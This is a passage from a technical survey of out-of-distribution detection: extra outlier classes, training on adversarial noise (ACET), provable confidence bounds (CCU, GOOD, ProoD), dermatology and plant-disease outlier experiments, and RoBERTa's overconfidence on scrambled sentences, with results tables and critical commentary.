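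In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already attributed overconfidence to linearity, using a less formal argument about images with many pixels. If a linear function has 784 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the most effective direction changes the output by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or 3.92. If the output is the first class's score minus the second's, this makes the first class about 50 times as probable relative to the second, although each pixel has changed only slightly. Unlike the theorem, which concerns points far from the data, this argument also explains why a small change to an image can be enough to cause overconfidence.

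The radial basis function networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested do not become confident far from the data, because each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on stored examples. The bumps fade with distance, so the logits approach 0 and the probabilities approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away this happens. For example, with ten classes, bumps of the form exp(−distance²), and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any point more than about 2.16 from every stored example.

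### The limits of the image range

An image can't move outward forever, because its pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The last region on a line may lie entirely outside this range, so the theorem doesn't prove that any valid image gets high confidence.

Hein and colleagues therefore tested this in practice by multiplying random noise by increasing factors until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the results to the valid range, which turns every value above 1 into 1. The networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, so the images look washed out, but they are valid inputs.

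Images within the valid pixel range can also be far apart in high dimensions. An all-white 28-by-28 image is 28 units away from an all-black one, because each of the 784 pixels differs by 1 and √784 = 28. In the two-class example, a distance of only 20 was enough for 99.995% confidence.

### The extra class far from the data

With an extra class, the theorem applies to all K+1 logits. The network still becomes almost certain far from the data, but it may choose the extra class, which is what a developer wants.

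In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) give a reason to prefer an extra class over training the network towards a uniform output on outliers. With the uniform target, keeping confidence at 1/K far from the data would require the logits of all K known classes to grow at the same rate in every outer region, and nothing in the training enforces this. With an extra class, that class's logit only has to grow faster than the others.

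They tested the idea with two known classes in two dimensions, each a round cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1. The centres were 20 units apart, and anything more than three standard deviations from both counted as an outlier. In one experiment, the training negatives lay close around the clouds, and the test outliers were spread over a square 100 units wide. The uniform-target network was highly confident about many distant outliers, while the extra-class network put the test outliers in the extra class.

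In the other experiment, the training negatives covered the whole square, and both methods worked. This suggests that the advantage of the extra class depends on where the negatives are, which may be another reason comparisons with the uniform target disagree. Vernekar and colleagues present these results as plots, without error rates.

The extra class is not guaranteed to have the highest logit in every direction away from the training data. Suppose that, at distance d beyond the edge of a cloud of training points, a known class has logit 0.6d and the extra class has logit 3 + 0.5d. Ignoring the other classes, the known class gets 12% of the probability at distance 10, 50% at distance 30 and 99.3% at distance 80. Training on negatives at distance 10 does little to correct this, because the network already assigns them to the extra class.

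In two dimensions, a developer can surround the known classes with negatives. Vernekar and colleagues also tried to generate the surrounding points with a GAN, as Lee and colleagues had done for images. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the two round clouds of known data but left parts of the edge uncovered. Surrounding the digits in 784 dimensions will presumably be harder.

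For a small network, a program can check which inputs the network assigns to the extra class. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), the program PREMAP2 calculates two boundaries around the region that a network assigns to its known classes. Everything outside the outer boundary certainly goes to the extra class, and everything inside the inner boundary certainly doesn't. An earlier method by Kotha and colleagues found only the outer boundary. On a network with two inputs, PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds to find an outer region about 1.1 times the size of the true one and 6.9 seconds to find an inner region about 0.9 times its size. The check covers only a square 4 units wide, and nobody has shown that it works for a network as large as an image classifier.

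### Training on the worst point near each noise image

Hein and colleagues also propose two methods for training image classifiers to give low confidence on noise. The methods differ in how they choose the noise images.

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of every training batch with real images and half with sampled noise images. Half of the noise images start as random pixel values and half as training images with their pixels shuffled. CEDA then blurs these images to create larger patches of light and dark, and restores the full contrast. On the noise, it penalises the logarithm of the network's confidence. Like the loss for a uniform target, this penalty is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

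Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) starts from the same noise but looks for the worst image nearby:

1. Draw a noise image.
2. Consider all valid images in which every pixel value differs from it by at most 0.3. This set is called a ball of radius 0.3.
3. Search the ball, in 40 gradient steps, for an image on which the current network is as confident as possible.
4. Apply the CEDA penalty to that image instead of the original noise, and update the network.
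5. Repeat with new noise, searching against the updated network.

The next table shows average confidence on new noise images and on the worst images that a longer, 200-step search found in the balls around them. The ideal is 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100.

| Known classes | Sampled noise: ordinary, CEDA, ACET | Worst-case noise: ordinary, CEDA, ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3%, 10.0%, 10.0% | 100.0%, 10.2%, 16.2% |
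| SVHN | 72.0%, 10.0%, 10.0% | 100.0%, 94.6%, 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5%, 10.0%, 10.0% | 100.0%, 98.5%, 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4%, 1.0%, 1.0% | 100.0%, 98.5%, 1.3% |

CEDA works well on sampled noise but fails on worst-case noise for three of the four datasets, where its AUROC is between 1.5% and 6.2%, so the altered noise nearly always got higher confidence than real images. The altered images still looked like noise, with no visible resemblance to the known classes. ACET kept AUROC above 99% on all four datasets, and its error on ordinary test images was at most 0.3 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

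CEDA's success on MNIST is surprising, because a single gradient step had fooled the noise-trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues. The blurred noise may have been better training material. The search may also have got stuck, since training on noise can make a network's output constant near that noise, which leaves the search no gradient to follow.

ACET corrects each error much sooner than the 2015 retraining by Nguyen and colleagues, who evolved new fooling images only after each network had finished training. ACET searches for worst-case images at every training step, against the network's current weights. With one noise image for each of the 60,000 digits over 100 epochs, it trains on about six million worst-case images. The search requires up to 40 extra gradient calculations per noise image.

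But the searches also differ in scope, since the 2015 search could produce any pattern a CPPN can generate, while ACET's covers only images near blurred noise, both in training and in the test. Hein and colleagues didn't evolve CPPN images against their networks, so their low worst-case figures don't show that ACET would have kept the 2015 search from finding confidently classified images.

Training on noise also helped with some real outliers but not others. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, AUROC on house numbers rose from 85.0% to 97.8% with CEDA and 98.1% with ACET. On CIFAR-100 photographs, AUROC stayed at about 85%. The MNIST network's average confidence on letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2% with ACET, partly because some letters look like digits.

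The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9. When the scaled images were clipped to the valid range, the share with over 95% confidence was 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but 50.2% on SVHN. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can guarantee low confidence far from the data.

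### CCU: a guarantee far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, made such a change with certified certain uncertainty (CCU). It adds two density models to the classifier. One estimates how concentrated the known images are at a point, and the other does the same for negatives from Tiny Images. Each is a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves. With f_in and f_out for the two densities, the final probability of class y (with known and negative images weighted equally) is

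p(y) = w × p_class(y) + (1 − w)/K, where w = f_in / (f_in + f_out)

The curves for known images are always narrower than those for negatives, so f_in falls faster as an input moves away from the data. The weight w therefore approaches 0, and the predicted probability of each class approaches 1/K, however confident the original classifier is.

For example, in one dimension, each density could be a single Gaussian centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At distance 1, w is 58%, which reduces a ten-class network's confidence from 100% to 62%. At distance 4, w is 0.5%, and the same network's confidence falls from 100% to 10.4%.

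CCU also lets one calculate the highest possible confidence in a ball around a given point. For each of five datasets, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. They measured distance in a way adapted to the training data instead of setting a fixed limit per pixel. They also searched the same balls for images on which other networks were more confident than on the median real test image.

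The search succeeded on every noise image against networks trained with outlier exposure, on all five datasets. On unaltered uniform noise, networks trained this way had an AUROC of at least 97.6%. After the search, their AUROC was 0.0% for SVHN and CIFAR-10. Against networks trained with ACET, the search succeeded on at most 3.5% of the noise images.

The experiment shows that OE networks fail in regions where low confidence is achievable and every image is close to random noise. It doesn't show that CCU is better everywhere, because the researchers' choice of balls guaranteed the attack's 0% success rate against CCU.

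The guarantee adds little error on most datasets. Compared with an ordinary network, CCU's error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 points on the three easier datasets, but from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. Its ordinary outlier detection was usually close to OE's. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was 94.2% for CCU and 95.3% for OE.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover outliers that resemble the known images, because a sum of bell-shaped curves describes photographs too crudely to tell a dog from a chimpanzee.

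### GOOD: bounds around real outliers

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) sought guarantees for such pictures in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), replaces ACET's search with a calculation called interval bound propagation.

The calculation replaces each pixel's value with a range of possible values and works out the resulting range at every layer. Suppose a unit computes 3 times one pixel minus 2 times another. If the pixels are 0.5 and 0.2, its output is 1.1. If each pixel can vary by 0.01 in either direction, the highest possible output is 3 × 0.51 − 2 × 0.19, or 1.15, and the lowest is 1.05. Carrying these ranges through to the logits gives an upper limit on the network's confidence for every image in the ball. GOOD trains the network to lower that limit on negatives.

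This limit holds for every image in the ball, including any bad ones a search might miss. But it can be much higher than the true maximum, because the calculation treats each layer's inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once, even when no single image produces that combination. The excess grows from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks.

For a picture of a chimpanzee, one GOOD network's confidence was provably below 22.7% for every CIFAR-10 class, even if every pixel value changed by up to 0.01. That is about 2.5 of the 255 steps of brightness, a change people can hardly see. An OE network also had low confidence on the original picture, but became overconfident after some changes within the same limit.

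The worst-case version of AUROC replaces each outlier with the image in its ball that gets the highest confidence. Searching for that image gives an upper estimate, since the search may miss it, and interval bounds give a guaranteed lower estimate. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01. "GOOD-100" applies the limit to all training negatives. "GOOD-80" applies it to the easiest 80% and trains on the other 20% without considering the balls around them.

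| Outliers | OE, ordinary → after search | GOOD-100, ordinary → guaranteed | GOOD-80, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 92.4% → 11.0% | 70.0% → 54.2% | 42.3% |
| House numbers | 97.6% → 3.7% | 75.5% → 56.9% | 38.0% |
| Classrooms | 98.9% → 20.0% | 75.2% → 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Uniform noise | 98.7% → 75.7% | 99.5% → 99.0% | 95.3% |

GOOD's guaranteed figures are higher than those OE achieved against an actual search, so GOOD is provably better in this worst case. On unaltered photographs it is much worse than OE, and GOOD-100 did worse even than an ordinary network trained without negatives, which had an AUROC of 84.3% on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues blame the pictures of known classes that remain in Tiny Images. Lowering the confidence limit for a truck used as a negative also lowers confidence on trucks from the known class, so they introduced GOOD-80, which raised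 ordinary AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs to 85.6%.

On SVHN, where the known images are easier to separate from the negatives, GOOD-100 was nearly ideal. Its guaranteed AUROC at a radius of 0.03 was at least 97.3% on all four kinds of outlier, and its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the ordinary network's 95.5%.

Results for the digit network were more mixed. Although its negatives were web pictures, GOOD-100 had an AUROC of 99.0% on unaltered handwritten letters and gave them an average confidence of 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for OE. Dhamija and colleagues' digit network had not learned to reject letters from photographs, so training for low confidence throughout a ball around each negative seems to make such negatives more useful. But at a radius of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC on letters was only 3.3%. A change that large can alter strokes substantially, and the search reduced AUROC only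 to 53.8%, so the true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report that GOOD-100 reaches 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only slightly below the OE network with the same design. This comparison doesn't show the accuracy lost by using that design, since a deeper network can reach about 95%.

### ProoD: moving the guarantee to a separate network

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this drawback by using separate networks for detection and classification. In their method, ProoD, a small network estimates q, the probability that an image is known, and an ordinary deep network classifies the image. ProoD combines the two outputs using CCU's formula, with q in place of w.

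If interval bounds prove that q stays below some limit throughout a ball, the final confidence there can't exceed limit × (1 − 1/K) + 1/K, because no class probability exceeds 1. For ten classes and a limit of 0.3, the maximum is 37%. The classifier can be of any design because the bound holds even if the classifier's own confidence is 1.

The small network is also designed to guarantee low confidence far from the data. Its last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, whose outputs can't be negative, and the weights applied to those outputs are all negative. Far from the data, at least one of the outputs normally keeps growing, which pushes q towards 0 and the final confidence towards 1/K. The proof assumes that at least one output keeps growing. Meinke and colleagues looked for exceptions by searching 100 directions for high values of q, and q fell to 0 in every one.

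They trained both networks with OpenImages pictures as negatives for the CIFAR datasets, and with the remaining ImageNet classes as negatives for a classifier of nine broad animal groups. The radius in the table is 0.01. "Smoothed noise" is random noise that has been blurred.

| Known classes | Outliers | OE, ordinary → after search | ProoD, ordinary → guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 91.1% → 0.9% | 89.8% → 46.1% |
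| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3% → 0.0% | 98.3% → 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.9% → 1.5% | 99.9% → 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.4% → 0.2% | 76.6% → 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 99.5% → 0.5% | 98.9% → 9.0% |
| Animal groups | Flowers | 96.9% → 0.2% | 96.9% → 57.5% |
| Animal groups | Aircraft | 99.7% → 0.4% | 99.8% → 67.4% |

ProoD and OE were about equally accurate on all three datasets, with 94.99% for ProoD and 94.91% for OE on CIFAR-10. A GOOD-80 network retrained on the same negatives reached only 87.39%, and no GOOD network trained on CIFAR-100 exceeded 25%. ProoD takes longer to train than OE. For the CIFAR datasets, its small network took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, in addition to a little over four hours for the classifier.

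The title's "almost for free" is fair for accuracy and ordinary detection, but the guarantee is weak. AUROCs of 46.1% and 9.0% are both below the 50% expected from guessing. They are much better than OE's results after a search, but they give a user little reason to trust the detector.

The guarantee also disappears at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. On CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues could prove only that ProoD accepts at most 99.9% to 100% of altered outliers, depending on the outliers. A search found alterations that got at least 98.7% of the outliers accepted. The researchers say no current method can give a non-trivial bound at this threshold.

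Part of the weakness comes from a deliberate compromise. On its own, the small network guaranteed an AUROC of 57.1% on CIFAR-100 photographs, but its ordinary AUROC was only 62.9%. Meinke and colleagues therefore raised its estimates of q by multiplying the odds that an image is known by about 20. As a result, the better classifier determined the result in most ordinary cases, but the limit was weaker.

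On uniform noise, the size of the ball matters a lot. A search within radius 0.01 reduced the CIFAR-10 OE network's AUROC only to 98.2%, although OE had failed completely in the larger balls of the CCU tests. On smoothed noise, a search within the same small radius reduced it to 1.5%. A network that does well on uniform noise, the most familiar kind of nonsense input, can therefore still fail on a slightly different kind.

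### How far to trust a failed search

Several worst-case results for methods without a proof were too optimistic. The outlier-mining paper *ATOM* reported almost perfect AUROC for its networks and for ACET after a search for worst-case noise within a radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues tested the published *ATOM* network for CIFAR-10 at a third of that radius, using several search methods and varied starting points. Its AUROC fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs and 8.6% on house numbers.

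ACET's results varied even more. With Tiny Images as the source of negatives, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100 photographs after their search. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with different code and with OpenImages as the source, and measured 4.0%. They report that the training sometimes produces almost no robustness. Such failures are easy to miss because flat regions can stop a search.

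Researchers still disagree about whether a proven bound is useful when it is low. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) objects that GOOD and ProoD can't compete at the common radius of 8/255 with detectors trained on worst-case noise found by a search. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guarantee for CIFAR-100 photographs falls from 46.1% to 39.2% at that radius. A detector without a bound may score much higher, but a better search could lower its score.

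Randomised smoothing can also provide a bound, by scoring many noisy copies of an input and combining the results. According to Meinke and colleagues, an early detector of this kind performed much worse than the best methods even on unaltered outliers. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) returns to smoothing to make detectors robust.

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) introduces SPADE, a method that measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest training example. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, to test whether that distance is extreme for the known data. If it is, the classifier rejects the input.

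The word "provably" means something different here than it does for ProoD. SPADE's theory describes the distances among training examples, and the paper's evidence that it catches altered images comes from experiments. A radial basis function network can guarantee low confidence because it measures distance between the images themselves. But SPADE measures distance between features, so a search might find an unrecognisable image whose features are close to those of a real one.

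## Outlier classes for unseen diseases and nonsense sentences

In a clinic, diseases missing from a classifier's training data are a bigger concern than worst-case noise. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* describes a network that classified skin lesions as melanoma or benign. The network was about as confident on actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two kinds of lesion it wasn't trained on, as on melanomas. The paper suggests adding an "other" class in future work.

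A developer working on one specific task can sometimes get unusually good negatives for an outlier class. For example, a clinic's records include photographs of many diseases too rare to have their own classes.

### Rare skin conditions as outlier classes

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used rare conditions in this way. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photographs of each case with ordinary digital cameras. Dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The known classes were the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each, such as acne, eczema and melanoma. The other 199 conditions were outliers, and each had a single role:

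- 68 conditions (1,111 cases) were negatives for training.
- 66 conditions (1,082 cases) helped to choose the settings.
- 65 conditions (937 cases) were unseen outliers for the test, alongside 1,192 cases of known conditions.

Known and rare cases came from the same clinics, so the network had to separate them by the skin itself rather than by sharpness or resizing method, the kind of shortcut that Peng and colleagues warned about. However, some of the unseen conditions are closely related to conditions among the negatives. For example, the network trained on diabetic and traumatic ulcers, and the test included pressure ulcers.

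Instead of one extra class, Roy and colleagues gave each of the 68 training conditions its own output, for a total of 94. Their hierarchical loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(condition) + λ × (−log p(group))

The group is either "known" or "outlier", and its probability is the sum of the outputs in that group. Suppose the network is given an image of a burn, one of the training outliers, and assigns 20% to "burn", 30% to the other outlier conditions and 50% to the known ones. The first part of the loss is 1.61 and the second is 0.69. If the network moves 40 points from the known conditions to the other outlier conditions, the first part stays at 1.61 but the second falls to 0.11. The second part therefore rewards the network for classifying a rare condition as an outlier, even if it picks the wrong one.

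In use, the outlier score is the sum of the probabilities of the 68 outlier outputs. Unseen conditions have no outputs of their own, so it no longer matters which of the 68 has the highest probability.

Roy and colleagues expected several outlier classes to work better than one because the outliers have little in common. The logit of a single outlier class is one weighted sum of features, which has to be high for burns, tattoos and hairy tongues alike. With separate classes, each condition can have its own weights. An unfamiliar rash that looks a little like a burn and a little like an insect bite might get 30% for each, which adds up to an outlier score of 60%.

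The method requires a diagnosis for every negative, which pictures collected from the web don't have. It also leaves few negatives for each of the 68 conditions, about 16 cases on average and only one or two for some.

### One outlier class or sixty-eight

The table shows averages over five networks, all of which started from a network pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs.

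| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives, softmax confidence | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One extra class | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0 | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0.5 | 75.1% | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 80.7% | 50.5% |

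Outlier exposure (OE) hardly helped, although it used the same negatives as the other methods. The analysis by Bitterwolf and colleagues suggests a reason. The network misdiagnosed about 30% of the known cases, so it probably gave many of those cases low confidence too, which made low confidence a poor sign of a rare condition. The probability of an extra class doesn't have this problem. But Roy and colleagues changed both the training target and the score, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

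Splitting the extra class into 68 classes raised AUROC by 2.7 points. Adding the group term with λ = 0.1 raised it by another 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between networks, but cut FPR95 by 7 points. With a larger λ, the group term dominated and accuracy on the known conditions fell to 50.5%. Roy and colleagues compare this to training a network only to tell known conditions from outliers.

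Skin outliers remained hard to detect even with the best setting, which had an FPR95 of 65.9%. This means that when the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, it gets about two thirds of the other group wrong.

Roy and colleagues then repeated the comparison from three other starting networks. Across all four, the hierarchical loss beat a single extra class on AUROC by 2.0 to 3.8 points. But accuracy on the known conditions rose only with the starting network in the table and fell by 2.3 to 5.3 points with the others. Roy and colleagues suspect that some of this drop occurred because they kept the version of each network with the best AUROC, while accuracy peaked at a different stage of training.

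AUROC also rose with the number of outlier conditions, from 72.1% with none to 73.1% with 17, 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect further conditions to help, though the last two steps added only 1.3 and 0.7 points. The number of cases increased along with the number of conditions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data.

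*Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* cites this work as evidence that OE significantly improves detection, even of conditions missing from training. That is true if "OE" covers any training on outliers, but with the uniform target, the gain was 0.8 points.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

For their final system, Roy and colleagues combined five networks that a search had picked from a pool of 40. All five used the hierarchical loss. The system reached an AUROC of 83.0%, compared with 76.4% for five networks with a single extra class and a more basic starting point. On the 64 test cases whose conditions could cause death or permanent harm if left untreated, AUROC rose from 81.6% to 89.2%. It also rose for every group of skin types, but the group with the darkest skin contained only 28 known cases and 18 outliers.

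AUROC gives no hint of where to set the threshold, so Roy and colleagues assigned a cost to each kind of mistake:

- A wrong diagnosis costs 1, whether the patient has a different known condition or a rare one.
- Refusing to diagnose a known condition costs 0.5, since the patient can still seek advice elsewhere.
- A correct diagnosis, or refusing to diagnose a rare condition, costs nothing.

A dermatologist checked these values, which Roy and colleagues call qualitative approximations. The combined system had a lower cost than the comparison system at every level of outlier detection, and its cost was lowest at the threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases.

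That threshold depends on how often rare conditions appear. Let p be the probability that a case is one of the known conditions, and m the probability that the network diagnoses such a case correctly. Giving the diagnosis has an expected penalty of 1 − pm, and refusing has an expected penalty of 0.5p. With m = 0.75, close to the system's accuracy, giving the diagnosis has the lower expected penalty only if p is above 80%.

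Known conditions made up only 56% of the test cases, compared with about 80% of the records from which the data came. For 1,000 cases in the test's proportions, diagnosing everyone would incur a total penalty of about 573 and refusing everyone 280, so a strict threshold looks very attractive. In the clinics' proportions, the penalties are about 390 and 400. A clinic that adopted the 92% threshold would therefore probably turn away too many patients with ordinary conditions.

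The penalty is also the same for every wrong diagnosis, so mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole counts no more than mistaking acne for folliculitis. Roy and colleagues had risk ratings for the rare conditions in the test but didn't use them here.

### Other medical outliers

In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) object that the hierarchical loss reduces outlier detection to recognising new classes. A clinic's classifier may also receive corrupted images or photographs unrelated to medicine. Roy and colleagues tested only photographs of skin conditions, so they did not measure how the 68 classes would respond to static or a CPPN pattern.

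Among later methods for data with many rare classes, COCL uses one outlier class and EAT uses several, according to Anudeep and Sundaresan. Their own method, MARVEL, instead adds a separate "outlier expert" trained only to distinguish known images from an auxiliary collection, so that rare known diseases are less likely to be classified as outliers. They report that it lowered average FPR95 by 13.02% on ISIC2019, a set of skin images, compared with the best earlier methods.

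Unseen diseases seem harder to detect in skin images than in some other medical images. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector trained with artificial outliers reached an AUROC of 91.0% on tissue slides but only 73.3% on Skin40, a dataset of skin diseases.

### Apple leaves and web photographs

An extra class did far better in independent researcher Devesh Shah's May 2026 evaluation on plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*. The known classes were healthy apple leaves and four diseases: scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. Shah used 15,675 photographs, 8,527 of them for training.

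The negatives were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. ImageNet-O was built from pictures that ImageNet classifiers get confidently wrong, so these were difficult negatives, though for a different kind of classifier. The test outliers were pictures of cars, textures and flowers from three other collections. The table shows AUROC for each collection and accuracy averaged over the five known classes.

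| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no negatives | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no negatives | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Extra class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| WOODS | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 91.6% |

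WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture of known images and outliers, of the kind a deployed system might collect. Shah considers this the most realistic setup, but it was the hardest to train. In early runs, one of its penalties grew without limit and validation accuracy collapsed.

Shah expected flowers to be the hardest outliers because they look most like leaves. For most of the methods, cars were about as hard. (The softmax figure for flowers is uncertain. The paper also gives it as 58%, which is roughly what 41.5% becomes if the score runs in the opposite direction.)

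The extra class made almost no errors, but Shah excludes it from the ranking and calls it an approximate upper bound because it assumes the developer knows the outlier distribution and has labelled examples of it from the start. He considers this rarely possible in practice, so he ranks energy fine-tuning as the best practical method.

The warning is sensible for an orchard, but it doesn't explain the gap in the table, because OE and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures, also labeled as outliers. None of the methods trained on pictures from the three test collections.

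Differences in training are a more likely explanation. Shah trained the extra-class network on leaves and outliers together from the beginning, while OE and energy fine-tuning only adjusted a finished leaf classifier. He tried training OE from the beginning too, but it didn't converge stably on so few images. The extra-class network also used separate yes-or-no outputs instead of softmax, and that change alone had raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%.

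The task may also be easier than it sounds, because the known images are all close-up photographs of apple leaves from one dataset. A network could do well by learning what those photographs have in common and rejecting everything else. Even the ordinary classifier, trained without any negatives, had learned some of this. When Shah scored flowers by how far their features were from those of the nearest training leaves, AUROC was 81%.

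A score of 99.9% therefore mainly shows that the network can tell apple leaves from unrelated pictures. Shah reports no results on held-out pictures from ImageNet-O, so the experiment can't show how much worse the methods do on outliers from a new source. It also doesn't test the outliers that a grower would probably photograph, such as leaves of another crop or an apple disease outside the four classes. Such a test would be closer to Roy and colleagues' test, where the best single network scored 79.4%.

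### Confident answers to scrambled sentences

A developer can make nonsense text by rearranging real examples, much as Roos did with digits. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) did this in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* for three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their experiments used RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT that developers can train further for such tasks.

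They scrambled the text in nine ways:

- Four changed the word order, by sorting the words alphabetically, reversing them, shuffling them, or replacing the second sentence with a sorted copy of the first.
- Four dropped, repeated, replaced or copied words, using the model's own gradients to judge which words mattered most.
- One used a crude statistical translation system to produce phrases typical of a given label.

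Human judges marked between 80% and 100% of the results as incomprehensible, depending on the method, compared with 8% of the original sentences.

Scrambling the words in film reviews barely lowered RoBERTa's confidence. Its average confidence was 99.8% before scrambling and 99.1% after, whereas an ideal model's would have dropped to 50%. It still classified one scrambled review, "a by-the-numbers do effort enhance franchise much n't that the to wo", as negative with 99.92% confidence. The model kept its original label for 84.8% of the reviews after scrambling. People who tried to label scrambled reviews were right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

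The cause is similar to that for the evolved starfish image, which had a starfish's colours but did not show one. A few telling words are usually enough to pick the right label, so training does little to teach the model to detect whether they form a sentence. When Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar trained a model only on shuffled reviews, it still labelled 92% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94% after normal training.

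They compared three remedies. The simplest rejects any input below a confidence threshold, without training on scrambled text. The second adds an entropy penalty and then applies a threshold. Like the uniform target, the penalty pushes the model towards equal probabilities on scrambled text. The third adds an "invalid" class. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on ordinary text and the second is the share of scrambled text that the model rejected.

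| Dataset | Threshold only | Entropy penalty and threshold | Invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does it follow?) | 83.4%, 58.0% | 86.1%, 89.2% | 85.4%, 97.1% |
| SNLI (does it follow?) | 88.0%, 54.7% | 89.7%, 93.5% | 90.9%, 98.4% |
| QQP (same meaning?) | 90.3%, 29.2% | 90.3%, 88.7% | 90.1%, 95.2% |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 89.5%, 36.8% | 88.2%, 99.4% | 88.7%, 99.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4%, 35.8% | 92.7%, 95.4% | 92.8%, 96.4% |

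A threshold alone did badly because the models' confidence was so similar on scrambled and real text. The invalid class rejected more scrambled text than the other methods on all five datasets, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points compared with the original models. Its lead over the entropy penalty was small on MRPC and film reviews.

But the models in the last two columns were trained on all nine kinds of scrambling and tested on the same nine, so the table can't show how they would handle a new kind.

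### Scrambling methods missing from training

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar therefore also trained models with an invalid class on one kind of scrambling and tested them on the others. The next table shows the share of scrambled text that the models rejected in some of these tests.

| Trained on | Shuffled | Words replaced | Words repeated | Words dropped | Translation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
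| Shuffled | 99.6% | 49.5% | 81.0% | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| Sorted copy | 67.8% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Words replaced | 49.2% | 99.1% | 45.3% | 19.3% | 65.2% |
| Words dropped | 94.4% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Translation system | 21.3% | 76.6% | 65.2% | 58.6% | 98.6% |

Every model did well at detecting the kind of nonsense it was trained on. The model trained on shuffled text also detected more than 99% of sorted and reversed text, but only a third of the sentences with dropped words.

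Training on sorted copies was the least useful. In those examples, the second sentence contains exactly the same words as the first, so the model could probably reject them by detecting the repetition, without using the grammar.

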